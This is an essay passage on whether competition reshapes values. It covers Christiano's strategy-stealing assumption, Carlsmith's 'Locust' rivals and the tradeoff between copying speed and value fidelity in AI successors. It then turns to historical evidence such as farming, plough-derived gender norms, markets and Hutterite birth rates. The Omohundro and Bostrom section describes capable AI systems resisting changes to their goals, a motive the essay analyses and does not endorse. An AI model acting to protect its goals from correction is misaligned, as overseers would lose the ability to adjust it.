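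Christiano expects competition to change values a great deal, by selection, and he approves of the result because he thinks people's long-term preferences are mostly altruistic. He guesses that a bargain among all of humanity's long-term values would be perhaps ten times worse than his own values, judged by his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admits that his impressions come largely from academics and intellectuals. Fanatics can also be patient, and a sect that wants to rule the world in a thousand years has the same reason to save as patient altruists do.

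Selection for patience has no obvious stopping point either. An owner who saves everything until year 1,000 will end up with far more than one who spends everything in year 100, but an owner who saves until year 2,000 will later overtake them both. If competition never ends, the eventual winner is an agent that never spends anything on what it wants, and so behaves just like a Locust. Shulman's settlers avoid this because they eventually have no more universe to settle. In other settings, patient altruists need some other date after which they can safely spend.

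Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts that far-sighted altruists might survive competition, but he expects altruism to remain a minority value. Much present-day compassion comes from emotions that are by-products of evolution, and competition could eliminate them. Corporations and states also plan strategically and already hold most of the power, and he doubts that caring about the next million years would help anyone displace them. His best objection is that a selfish person who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason to be patient as any altruist, so selection for patience needn't be selection against selfishness. Cooperation among the powerful will probably survive because it benefits them, but Tomasik is less sure about concern for animals and other beings that have nothing to offer in return.

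In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, listed three assumptions behind the argument: people will build long-range planners with stable values before much more evolution takes place, the planners will receive the altruistic values that people still have by then, and the planners will be able to survive alongside less stable competitors. Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways in the short term, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence, and that he hadn't addressed this. He put the chance that humanity would handle it between 50 and 90 per cent. The argument is therefore weakest for the period before the planners exist, when people would still be waiting to make a deferred choice.

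### Copying a rival's strategy

Six years later, Christiano (2019) named the underlying idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The term comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes avoid losing by adopting whatever strategy would have won for the opponent. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI system with alien goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for, as with a bank balance but not a warehouse full of paperclips. People who want to defer a choice need this kind of influence because they don't yet know what they will want.

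Christiano takes the main argument from Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher. Suppose that AI systems with alien goals control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI systems, and each group could copy what the AI systems do. By symmetry, all 100 groups should do equally well on average, so the humans keep 99 per cent of the influence. A majority can always copy a minority in this way, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

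The symmetry depends on the total being fixed. If the players can also destroy things, a small faction might threaten to ruin the world unless it gets half of it. The majority can't usefully make the same threat, since it has 99 per cent to lose. The outcome also depends on how much each side devotes to the contest. If the AI faction devotes everything to the long-run future and the humans devote only a tenth of their resources, using the rest for their present lives, the AI faction's share of influence rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. Christiano regards this as a one-off advantage that a majority could recover, for instance by taxing savers. Wei Dai replied that even a one-off advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value.

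Christiano treats the assumption as an approximation that is good enough to reason with, and lists eleven ways it could fail. Wei Dai suggested that it is better understood as a goal, which is to build AI systems that let humans compete without giving up their own ends. That seems right, because whether human values can survive competition depends partly on what people build. Christiano thinks the assumption is most likely to fail because people don't manage to build AI systems that do what their owners want.

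### Races that everyone would like to stop

In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that discussions of competition often treat two different problems as one. In the first, competition leaves every party worse off than some available alternative. For example, two countries build large arsenals because each fears the other, though both would rather have small ones and spend the savings elsewhere. Similarly, two civilisations might burn galaxies to outrun each other when both would prefer to slow down. The parties could all gain from an agreement, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help them make and keep one. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, likewise thinks that our descendants' personalities in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

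Carlsmith also raises the problem that some values may be inherently less competitive than others. Coordination doesn't help with this problem in the same way, because agents with more competitive values may not want the competition to stop.

Locust values are his clearest case. An agent that wants to make paperclips has a reason to leave some galaxies intact, since it needs the material, so someone who wants happy lives can make a deal with it for both to slow down. A Locust only wants to burn each galaxy and move on to the next, so it gains nothing by slowing down. If burning everything makes an agent even slightly faster, anyone who needs some of the material later has to either accept a disadvantage or burn material they need. An arms race with Locusts could have the same result if the Locusts like building weapons for its own sake.

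The replies to the talk mostly concern how often such a rival would appear and how much it could take. One commenter thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that defenders have the advantage in space, and inferred that leaving Locusts unopposed would lose roughly 20 per cent of the future's expected value. That estimate assumes that Locusts take nearly everything if attackers have the advantage and nearly nothing otherwise. During the questions, an audience member proposed that everyone else could agree to tolerate any values except locust ones. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be much smaller if only a narrow range of values had to be kept from power. He also admitted that he cheats a little by choosing the one rival that no bargain can satisfy. A real process that generates competitors might never produce a pure Locust.

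Competition could still partly change what agents value. Carlsmith expects each step towards valuing growth for its own sake to bring some advantage. These steps can be small and unintended, since agents under pressure can come to value the means they use as ends.

### Advantages that a rival cannot copy

An agent that won't do certain things, most familiarly for moral reasons, can be at a disadvantage even against a rival with ordinary goals. If one side will lie, steal and break treaties and the other won't, the honest side can't copy its rival's best moves and stay honest. It may still win, because a reputation for honesty attracts partners, but that is a different strategy, and the symmetry argument doesn't guarantee that it will work. An audience member pointed out that bad agents can have scruples too, which might disadvantage them just as much. Carlsmith accepted this. A single rival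 without the relevant scruple is enough to show a disadvantage, but whether such a rival exists and is powerful is a separate question.

In other cases nothing forbids the winning strategy, but using it destroys part of what the agent wants to protect. Suppose that the most productive economy runs on workers who suffer. An agent that cares only about paperclips can use such workers without compromising its goal. An agent that cares about suffering can use them too, and later spend the wealth they produce on happy lives, but by then it will have done a great deal of harm by its own standards. It might think this worthwhile if the competition lasts a million years and the enjoyment afterwards lasts a billion, but probably not if those durations are reversed. Carlsmith considers the past hundred years too small a sample to show that tyranny or exploitation wouldn't be more competitive under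 other conditions, though people often take comfort from the success of liberal democracies in that period.

Some values also require an agent to protect something that rivals can attack. An AI system that serves human beings has to keep them alive, perhaps because only they can tell it what they eventually want. Christiano's example is a rival that threatens to release an engineered plague, which would hurt humans but not machines. Machines are vulnerable too, for example through the infrastructure they run on, so either side could have the advantage. A comment on Carlsmith's talk raised a more extreme threat. If agents could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached, a faction with very few resources could ruin the future for everyone else.

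Persuasion works differently, because the target may keep everything it owns. Christiano imagines a world in which it is easier to win people over to a simple slogan, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, than to something subtle. Supporters of the slogan can then grow in number by arguing, and supporters of subtler values can't do the same. An AI system instructed to do whatever a particular person wants has a related weakness, since a rival can redirect all of its power by changing that person's mind. The person could stop talking to strangers, but few people would accept that to protect their values. Christiano is less worried about persuasion by arguments he would endorse, but he would not be reassured by an argument that a computer had found by searching every possible argument for one that convinced people.

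Finally, a rival may be less careful. It might take risks with technology that could destroy everyone, or adopt a strategy without asking whether it would approve of the results. One commenter on the talk worried about a race to launch space probes, in which people who want to reflect first would start late. Flexible influence is meant to avoid this delay by letting people launch now and decide later, as Shulman's probes do when they wait for orders. But this works only for decisions that can wait until after the launch. If the first launch also settles who owns what, or allows Locusts to spread, part of the choice is made before people reflect. Carlsmith adds that some agents may not care if their successors' values drift, and so keep the resources that others would use to prevent it.

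### Losing power and losing values

Most of these failures change who holds power without changing what anyone wants. An honest civilisation that loses power to a dishonest one can remain honest, and the victims of a threat still want what they wanted before they gave in. These losses belong to the covariance term of the Price equation. They still undermine a choice made later if influence over that choice depends on resources. But the losers can say what has gone wrong, and a rule that fixed everyone's share of the vote in advance would protect them.

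Persuasion is the clearest exception. It changes what people vote for without taking away their seats or votes, so a rule about shares would not stop it.

The remaining cases can start as a loss of power and turn into a change of values, because an agent can choose to give up a value that puts it at a disadvantage. If a digital mind's objection to cruelty puts it at a disadvantage of 1 per cent per period, a mind that keeps the objection shrinks to half its rival's size in 69 periods. It could instead ignore the objection until the competition ends, which is strategy-stealing in the strict sense and leaves its values unchanged. Or it could edit the objection out, perhaps because ignoring it is distressing or slow. That also removes the disadvantage, but once the competition ends, the mind may have no reason to restore the objection unless it kept some other value that makes it want to, such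 as a wish to honour what it used to care about.

Humans usually can't edit themselves, but if they act for long in ways that don't reflect their values, those values may change. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk observed that people use the word "values" both for goals unrelated to survival and for the habits that keep an animal or a traditional culture going. Strategy-stealing is natural for an agent with values of the first kind, because it can treat any method as a tool. An agent whose values are largely habits begins to change them when it adopts a new method. The councillor's son started out with the same strategy as his mother. The symmetry argument is about how much influence such a strategy wins, and it assumes that people who use it for twenty years will still want the meadow.

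## What does it cost to keep values stable while competing?

An agent that plans to compete now and choose its future later can guard against changes in what it wants. The councillor could keep her son away from the brickworks, or leave politics every few years to see whether she still misses the meadow. But her rivals would keep selling bricks in the meantime, which would give them an advantage. The music-lovers face a similar problem when they copy themselves. They can check that each copy will return to music after the year is over, or skip the check and make more copies.

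Fidelity is how closely the values of an agent's later self, copies or successors match its present values. Strategy-stealing works only if fidelity stays high until the competition ends, and keeping it high takes resources.

### Why a careless agent might gain on a careful one

One contributor to the online debate about the long-term future has argued that the competitive disadvantage of keeping values stable could let competition go on shaping values indefinitely, and gives that outcome a probability of more than 30 per cent. Agents that love leisure can work as hard as their rivals until they have won enough resources, but they need to know that whoever inherits those resources will still love leisure. An agent that is glad to see any successor of its own in power can adopt a new design for its successors as soon as the design works, while the leisure-lovers are still testing how it affects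 their successors' values.

People already make choices like this about their own later selves. Some give money away while young because they fear losing the wish to give, and some devout people avoid learning things that might shake their faith. Both precautions make it harder to gain wealth or knowledge. An agent that doesn't trust its copies will likewise be slow to make them. Countries have taken the opposite risk by founding colonies that later broke away. Some of these colonies became influential enough to extend the parent country's influence too. How far this counts as success depends on what the parent country wanted. The United States spread English further than Britain could have alone, but Britain lost the authority it had fought to keep.

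Ignoring fidelity altogether isn't the best policy either, because an agent whose successors all want something else leaves few successors like itself. The contributor therefore expects competition to favour an intermediate level of fidelity that varies with circumstances.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. A lineage that never checks its successors doubles in every generation, but 10 per cent of its members stray, losing the original values. Moderate checks reduce growth to a factor of 1.95 and straying to 2 per cent. Complete checks prevent straying but reduce growth to 1.70. The lineage competes with a rival that starts at the same size and checks moderately. Strays never regain the original values, but they multiply as fast as the rest of their lineage.

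| Checks | Growth factor | Faithful successors per faithful member | Faithful members' share of everyone after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.80 | 8% |
| Moderate | 1.95 | 1.91 | 33% |
| Complete | 1.70 | 1.70 | 6% |

The lineage that uses moderate checks wins by a wide margin, but by the end a third of its members have other values. An agent might knowingly accept that loss because preventing it would set it back further.

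The contributor speculates that the best level of fidelity is lower near a frontier, which could be a region of unclaimed space or a new class of designs for minds. Lineages gain more from speed when resources are unclaimed, and unfamiliar designs are harder to check. Far from any frontier, the supply of resources is fixed, so the average lineage can't grow and has less to gain from haste. Shulman's settlers would spend their whole race at a frontier, but they could avoid part of the difficulty by using one well-tested probe design throughout.

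If this argument is right, people can't rely on AI systems to compete for resources first and then serve human wishes later. An AI system fanatically devoted to paperclips would have the same trouble keeping its goal. The contributor guesses that a future run by whatever minds emerged from such competition would be about 10 per cent as good as one humans controlled, but still better than a future devoted to paperclips.

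### Why capable agents would protect their goals

An agent that can foresee this process has a strong reason to resist it. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions, which assign a number to how desirable each outcome is. His standard example is a robot that wants only to win games of chess. He writes in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that the robot would resist if someone tried to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicts that a self-improving system will study itself in detail before modifying itself, because a change to its goals would affect everything it did afterwards.

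In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this motive goal-content integrity. He considers it in a sense more basic than survival, since a software agent can lose any particular body as long as something with its goals continues to exist.

Both allow for exceptions, and competition could make several of them common. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and let others see it, to deter attack. It might come to value keeping its promises so that partners will trust it, or delete a rarely used part of its goals to save storage. Omohundro suggests that a defeated system would rather accept altered goals that preserve some of the original ones than be destroyed. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a hypothetical stronger AI that captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems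 instead. The captive might comply if refusing would leave the world with fewer paperclips. An agent could make many such small concessions, each sensible by its current goals, and end up with little of what it originally wanted.

Philosophers also dispute whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that it doesn't. They reason that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal by the time it fails to pursue it. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic imagined Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. The critic thinks it would be irrational for her to decide not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall when she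 makes that decision and is choosing not to have one.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formally studied how an agent's way of evaluating the future affects whether it keeps its goals. An agent resists changes to its goals if it judges the future by its current ones. If it instead judges each future by the goals it will have then, it has a reason to give itself goals that are easy to satisfy. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even agents with randomly selected desires are biased towards preserving them.

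This part of the dispute is largely conceptual. Even if we settled it, we would not know which kinds of agent people will build, or how much competitiveness an agent loses by keeping its values stable. Omohundro gives a good reason to expect capable agents to want to preserve their goals, but an agent that wants to preserve them perfectly may be unable to do so and still keep up with its competitors.

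### How cheap could fidelity become?

Storing an agent's goals separately from its knowledge and planning methods could make fidelity easy to maintain, because the agent could improve everything else and leave the goals alone. The advocate of intermediate fidelity replies that today's powerful AI systems are too messy for this, and that freezing a component labelled "utility function" wouldn't guarantee that the whole system kept pursuing the same things. The meaning of a goal can also shift while its wording stays the same, as when a town charter protects "the meadow" and later councils count a grassed-over clay pit as a meadow. Bostrom notes that an agent might need to restate its goals when it changes its ontology, meaning its account of what the world contains.

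Better copying would also help keep values stable. Humans die and can't read one another's minds, so they are bad at passing on their values, whereas digital minds might have neither problem. But biology may not fully explain why human values change. Societies also differ in how hard they try to instil their values, and the contributor points out that the most powerful ones today are not those that try hardest. This is weak evidence that societies benefit from letting values change, since open societies may be powerful for other reasons, such as a free press that exposes incompetent officials.

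Even perfect copies can change as they learn. Bostrom thinks a society might have to ban individual experiments and social reorganisation to prevent every unwanted change, and he considers such a "fossilized" world undesirable in itself. Agents that prevented all such change could therefore lose some of what they hoped to preserve.

Another reply to the contributor relies on the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If so, for every ruthless competitor there could be an equally able agent that loves music. But Bostrom adds that the thesis is only about logical possibility, so some combinations may be hard to build. Equally able minds may also find some goals harder than others to build into a successor. A subtle taste in music, for example, might be harder to pass on than a wish for as many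 successors as possible.

An agent can be careless about which goals its successors have and still be coherent. Coherence theorems show, roughly, that an agent either acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function or leaves itself open to exploitation. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving in circles. Rivals can exploit such preferences, so competition should favour agents with coherent ones, and those agents will protect them. But an agent that coherently wants power for a wide range of successors also has a utility function, and it is easier to satisfy than one that values only music-loving successors. Competition could therefore remove circular preferences without helping the music-lovers.

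The remaining disagreement is mainly about how many resources checks would take. If complete checks in the example reduced growth only from 2.00 to 1.999, the lineage that used them would make up about 62 per cent of the population after twenty generations, and all of its members would be faithful. Critics of the contributor's argument expect checks to become far less demanding. One of them reasons that a civilisation able to dismantle stars could devote ten times the necessary resources to verifying a successor and hardly notice, whereas a hostile successor would be a disaster. Working out how to verify minds might take an agent a lot of effort, but it would have to do most of that work only once. On this view, there are at most a few generations during which competition could change values.

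The contributor replies that the problem may get harder as the minds grow. A superintelligence could almost certainly work out in five minutes how to give its own goals to a human-sized mind. But its successor might be another superintelligence with an unfamiliar design, and every new design might require new ideas.

This is an empirical dispute about how the time and resources needed to verify a new mind compare with the advantage of building it quickly, and the answer may change as technology improves. The critic quoted above accepts that an agent in a close race might risk some damage to its values to finish a successor sooner, but expects this to happen rarely and only early on. Early damage could still matter for a deferred choice, because if perfect checks arrive after values have changed, they will preserve the changed values.

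Bostrom calls a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level a singleton. A singleton would have no outside rival to hurry it, but its parts could still compete, for instance for budgets or computing time. Bostrom thinks a stable singleton would have to regulate itself so that no internal challenge to its constitution could arise. The contributor suspects that a singleton that suppressed all internal competition would risk decaying from within. A commenter offered the human body as a counterexample, since tens of trillions of cells cooperate in it. The body can restrain its cells for decades, but cancer shows that this restraint can fail, and a singleton might need its own to last for millions of years.

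### A slow leak

Bostrom points out that the original values could fade if fidelity is very good but not perfect, even if nobody gains a competitive advantage by changing their values. To preserve the original values, their holders would have to live forever without changing their preferences, or reproduce almost exclusively in ways that pass those preferences on undiluted. If some of them occasionally convert to other values, at least as many agents must convert back.

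Even a small net loss adds up over many generations. If 0.1 per cent of those who hold the original values lose them in each generation and nobody regains them, the share who still hold them after t generations is 0.999ᵗ. That is 90 per cent after 100 generations, half after 693 and 37 per cent after 1,000.

Now suppose that 0.02 per cent of the converts return in each generation. If x is the share of the population with the original values, the share in the next generation is

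x′ = x(1 − 0.001) + 0.0002(1 − x)

This share stops changing when losses equal returns, so that 0.001x = 0.0002(1 − x), which gives x = 1/6. If everyone starts with the original values, the share falls to about 42 per cent after 1,000 generations and 17 per cent after about 5,000. A population in which nobody held those values at the start would also settle at one sixth. Given enough time, the division of votes would therefore depend only on how easily agents lose and regain each value, not on what people wanted when they agreed to wait.

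Bostrom's condition concerns the number of agents who convert in each direction, so equal rates of conversion are not enough to preserve a large majority. To keep 90 per cent of agents on the original values, the rate of return would have to be nine times the rate of loss, because nine times as many agents could leave as could come back.

The original values disappear much faster if the converts also have a competitive advantage. Suppose the converts' numbers grow by 1 per cent per generation relative to everyone else's. If nobody returns, the original values fall to half the population in about 226 generations instead of 693, and to about 0.02 per cent after 1,000 generations instead of 37 per cent. The converts can grow this quickly from nothing because the leak keeps adding new members, who then multiply.

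The return flow of 0.02 per cent is also less effective, and now stabilises the original values at only 1.8 per cent of the population. It would have to be about 0.19 per cent, more than nine times as large, to keep them at one sixth.

Stopping the copying errors late would also achieve less if the converts had an advantage. If someone invented perfect copying after 100 generations and the converts had no advantage, the original values would keep their 90 per cent share permanently. With the 1 per cent advantage, the converts would already make up about 15 per cent of the population and would reach half in another 171 generations, without any further conversions.

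### Drift with and without a direction

Value drift isn't always biased in one direction. Suppose the weight each lineage gives to leisure moves up or down by 0.001 in every generation, with equal probability. A typical lineage moves by about 0.001 × √t after t generations, which is 0.01 after 100 generations and 0.05 after 2,500. But about as many lineages move up as down, so the average over a large population hardly changes. The transmission term in the Price equation therefore stays close to zero, even though few lineages keep exactly the values they started with.

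Competition can add a steady trend to these random movements. If long hours also reduce how much every lineage values leisure by 0.0001 per generation, the effect after 100 generations is 0.01, no larger than the typical random movement. After 2,500 generations it is 0.25, five times the typical random movement over that period. The trend would be easy to miss in a single lineage watched for a short time, but it would show much sooner in the average of many lineages.

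If many lineages have drifted from the original values at random, their departures may roughly cancel when they make a later choice by vote or bargain. This can't happen if one lineage chooses for everyone. Including more lineages in the vote also doesn't help if competition has moved them all in the same direction.

Random drift can also create new values, which selection can't do. If a new value helps its holders compete, they multiply, and the population shifts toward that value even though it arose at random.

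However, a clear direction doesn't prove that competition is responsible, because the one-way leak has a direction even when converts gain no advantage. People might lose a complicated value more often than they regain it simply because there are many ways to get it wrong, as with the half-remembered songs in Nettle's simulation. That kind of loss should look much the same in populations under different competitive pressures and continue after the pressures end. If competition is directing the drift, populations under different pressures should tend to move towards different values, and the movement should slow when the pressure stops.

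## Have past competitive pressures left lasting marks on human values?

Human history offers several rough tests of whether competition has directed value drift and whether the effects have lasted. The tests are rough because several things usually changed at once.

### How farming replaced foraging

The spread of farming is Assadi's main historical example of a change that competition drove and nobody chose. Twelve thousand years ago, almost everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Farmland yields more food than the same area of hunting ground, so farming communities could support more people than foraging bands. As the farmers grew in number, they fought the foragers over land and tended to win. Over thousands of years the foragers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone farmed.

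Most foragers probably wouldn't have chosen farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease, and Jared Diamond has called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody made the decision. Samuel Bowles estimated the calories produced per hour of labour in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (2011), and found no sign that farming produced more than foraging. But competition for land favoured groups that produced more food per hectare, even if they produced no more per hour. A band that kept foraging could therefore have lived better than its farming neighbours and still have lost its territory.

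Archaeologists have long disputed how far farmers displaced foragers and how far foragers copied farmers. Assadi says only that displacement is a plausible reading of results such as those of a 1991 study by Sokal and colleagues, which compared gene frequencies among living Europeans with the dates when farming reached each region. Ancient DNA has since greatly strengthened the case for displacement in Europe. The first farmers in most of the continent descended mainly from Anatolian migrants, although they mixed with local foragers over the following millennia.

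*Genomic insights into the origin of farming in the ancient Near East* (Lazaridis et al., 2016) reports that the first farmers of the southern Levant and of Iran's Zagros mountains were genetically distinct, and that each group descended from local hunter-gatherers. Because foragers in those regions became farmers themselves, any change in their values would count as adaptation, whereas most of the change in Europe would count as selection.

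But genes and skeletons can't show what these people wanted. A family that started sowing barley because it had lost its hunting grounds may have felt the same way about its fields as the councillor did about the brickworks.

### Whether each economy produces its own values

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris argues that the way a society obtains energy limits how it can organise itself, and that its members come to hold values that suit that organisation. In his account, foragers share food and dislike anyone who tries to rule them, but tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers accept kings, landlords and the authority of husbands, and are less tolerant of violence. People in societies that burn fossil fuels favour political and gender equality, accept some inequality of wealth, and condemn violence more strongly than farmers do.

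Morris argues that societies whose values suited their source of energy did better than others and gradually replaced them. If he is right, competition has changed human values enormously. But farmers had accepted hierarchy for thousands of years, and most of their descendants rejected much of it within about two centuries of adopting fossil fuels. Farming values seem to have lasted only as long as farming did, so his account gives poor support to the premise that a change in values outlasts the pressure that caused it.

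The evidence for the theory is also weak in places. Three ways of obtaining energy are a very small sample, and much of what we know about foragers' values comes from recent groups living on land that farmers didn't want. Farmers might also have accepted rank because it made irrigation and storage easier to manage, even if they had no rivals.

Christine Korsgaard, a moral philosopher, replies in the same volume that Morris conflates the values people actually hold at some time with the values they ought to hold. A farmer who believed in the divine right of kings thought that kings really had that right, not that the belief was useful for agriculture. She argues that people can't regard their own values merely as tools for capturing energy and go on holding them in the same way. She also suggests that social conditions may distort a human capacity to recognise what is valuable, in which case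 the farmers' hierarchies were never right for them.

Her reply leaves Morris's history largely intact, but it changes what someone should conclude from it. If the brick-loving councillors learned that they had come to like brick because of rivalry, they would have a reason to ask whether their taste was justified, though they might still decide that it was.

### What the plough left behind

Some studies examine a single pressure that has since disappeared for most people, and the best known concerns the plough. The economist Ester Boserup proposed in 1970 that ideas about women's work go back partly to farm tools. Women can do much of the work where people farm with hoes and digging sticks. Pulling a plough, or controlling the animal that pulls it, takes upper-body strength. Ploughing also leaves fewer weeds for women and children to clear, and it is hard to do while minding a child. Plough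 societies therefore tended to send men to the fields while women worked at home, and people came to think this arrangement was natural. Most of their descendants have never touched a plough, so if their attitudes still differ from other people's, the difference has outlasted its original cause.

Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested this idea in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*. They matched records of 1,265 pre-industrial ethnic groups to a map of 7,612 languages to estimate the share of each country's or district's present inhabitants whose ancestors used the plough. They then compared this share with women's employment and survey answers, controlling for features of the ancestral society such as its climate, livestock and political organisation.

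The table compares people whose ancestors all used the plough with people whose ancestors never did. The last two rows concern the statement that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce.

| Outcome and comparison | Sample | Difference with plough ancestry, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the labour force, across countries | 165 countries | −12.4 |
| Women in the labour force, across districts within countries | 47,587 women in 78 countries | −0.2, indistinguishable from zero |
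| Women in the labour force, across ethnic groups within districts | 4.5 million women in 8 countries | −4.0 |
| Women in the labour force, US-born daughters of immigrants | 57,138 women | −4.4 |
| Agreement that men have more right to scarce jobs, across districts within countries | 87,528 people in 79 countries | +10.0, borderline |
| Agreement that men have more right to scarce jobs, European-born children of immigrants | 13,024 people | +7.3 |

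In countries whose people descend from plough users, the share of firms with a female owner is also about 15 percentage points lower, and women's share of seats in parliament is about 5 points lower. These gaps are sizeable, but plough ancestry accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation between countries in women's labour force participation.

Societies that already wanted women at home might have been readier to adopt the plough. To deal with this, Alesina and colleagues used instruments, which are variables that affect plough use and are assumed to affect women's work only through it. They measured how much of the land within 200 kilometres of each group's historical centre could grow wheat, barley and rye, which benefit greatly from ploughing, and how much could grow sorghum and two kinds of millet, which benefit less. With these instruments, the estimated effect on women's participation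 rises from 12.4 points to 21.6.

The larger estimate is somewhat doubtful. It is valid only if the suitability of land for particular crops affects women's work solely through use of the plough. But land suited to sorghum and millet hardly predicts whether a group used the plough, yet it predicts about 19 points higher participation by women today, so it seems to affect their work in some other way. The two crop measures also fail a standard test of whether they give consistent answers for women's participation, though they pass it for firm ownership and seats in parliament.

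Women's employment barely differs between plough and non-plough districts of the same country, but attitudes toward women do differ. Alesina and colleagues suggest that a person's district is too crude a measure of ancestry, and they again find an employment gap in census data that record ethnicity directly. That may be right, but a crude measure should have weakened the results for attitudes too. Another possibility is that people in plough districts kept the old opinions about women while the local economy gave women much the same work as elsewhere. In that case, employment data alone would not reveal the difference in values.

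### Values that travelled

The children of immigrants provide the most direct evidence that the plough affected values. In countries with a history of plough farming, old laws might keep women out of work even if nobody believed in the old roles any more. But the daughters of emigrants from these countries grow up in the United States under the same institutions as everyone else's daughters, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from what their families taught them.

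Alesina and colleagues found that the gap in labour force participation grew from 4.4 points to 6.2 when both of a woman's parents came from the same country. Among married women with both parents from one country, it was 13.6 points. Wives of men from plough cultures were also about 5 to 7 points less likely to work. Comparing these figures with the gap across countries, Alesina and colleagues attribute roughly 35 to 50 per cent of the plough's total effect to norms that people carry with them. The rest could come from laws, industries and institutions.

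Emigrants aren't a random sample of their home country's people, and they can recreate some of its customs by living near one another. The European result is also fragile, since it shrinks by about half without a control for the home country's present income. Bertoli and colleagues argued in 2025 that self-selection into foreign ancestries matters for such studies.

The economist Alessandro Cigno argues that the gap need not reflect inherited beliefs. In *A Strictly Economic Explanation of Gender Norms* (2020), he suggests that descendants of ancient farmers may have an interest in marrying one another, and so in keeping the old division of labour even in an economy that rewards education instead of strength. A woman who expects to marry within her community might then stay at home because her suitors expect it, whatever she would prefer. Cigno's account explains the employment figures better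 than it explains why the children of immigrants in Europe say in a survey that men deserve the jobs.

Researchers have also criticized the statistics in these studies. Neighbouring places resemble one another in many ways, so two unrelated things that both vary smoothly across a map can look strongly connected. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three basic checks for this problem to 25 studies from leading journals. The effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) suspect that the unusually strong results in this literature come from inadequate controls for spurious correlation.

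The plough result has held up fairly well so far. *The effect of plough agriculture on gender roles* (Baiardi and Naghi, 2024) reanalyses the data using machine learning and finds an even larger effect on women's employment. *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality* (Vu, 2025) reports that the link passes a falsification test and holds with other measures of inequality and after correcting for spatial dependence. Another version of the paper traces the norms through oral traditions, but finds that parents pass them on to their children substantially less strongly in some settings.

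A related finding has held up less well. Giuliano and Nunn claimed in 2021 that people attach less importance to tradition if their ancestors lived through more variable climates, presumably because old customs are a poor guide to new conditions. In *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) compared the article with its computer code and found several major inconsistencies. The relationship was more nuanced once the code matched the text. It is therefore still unclear when people keep traditions and when they drop them.

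*Persistence a critical review* (2023) distinguishes three questions about such research: whether historical differences persist, whether researchers can identify their causes from historical data, and whether culture transmits them. The plough evidence is good on persistence, decent on culture and weaker on cause. It provides little evidence about competition, because in Boserup's account the plough changes which member of a household is more productive in the field, and this could happen without rival societies nearby. Alesina and colleagues describe models in which beliefs spread because they bring higher payoffs, but they don't test whether plough societies with the new norms outcompeted those without them. If the plough result is right, values can outlast the conditions that produced them by many generations. Values that came from competition might do the same, but that is an inference.

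### Markets and fairness

Markets involve competition more directly. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports experiments in 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Tsimane horticulturalists in Bolivia, city workers in Ghana and residents of a small town in Missouri. It measures market integration as the share of its calories that a household bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering.

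In the dictator game, one player receives about a day's local wage and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous partner. In the ultimatum game, the partner can refuse the offer, and then neither player gets anything. In the third-party punishment game, an onlooker can pay to fine a player who gives too little.

Average offers in the dictator game ranged from about a quarter of the money to nearly half, and they were higher in populations that bought more of their food. The statistical model predicts that someone who follows a world religion such as Islam or Christianity, in a community that buys all its food, will offer more than someone who practises a local religion in a community that buys none. The predicted difference is roughly 23 percentage points in the dictator game, 20 in the ultimatum game and 11 in the punishment game. Part of each difference comes from religion, so the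 association with markets alone is smaller.

These results fit Millidge's claim that competition can make people kinder, but they don't separate competition from the other effects of markets. Markets make sellers compete, but they also teach strangers to deal honestly for mutual gain, which may explain the generous offers. Causation could also run the other way, since communities that already treated strangers fairly would find trade easier. The study doesn't test whether the effect would outlast the markets. The researchers only observed people under their current market conditions, so we don't know how people in Missouri would divide the money two generations after their shops had closed.

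### Selection through birth rates

Differences in birth rates are the most literal case of selection. Bostrom gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect in North America that opposed all birth control and regarded a large family as a divine blessing. The average Hutterite woman had nine children. Eaton and Mayer, whose 1953 study Bostrom cites, counted 443 Hutterites in 1880 and 8,542 in 1950, growth of more than 4 per cent a year. At that rate, they would number eight billion before 2300.

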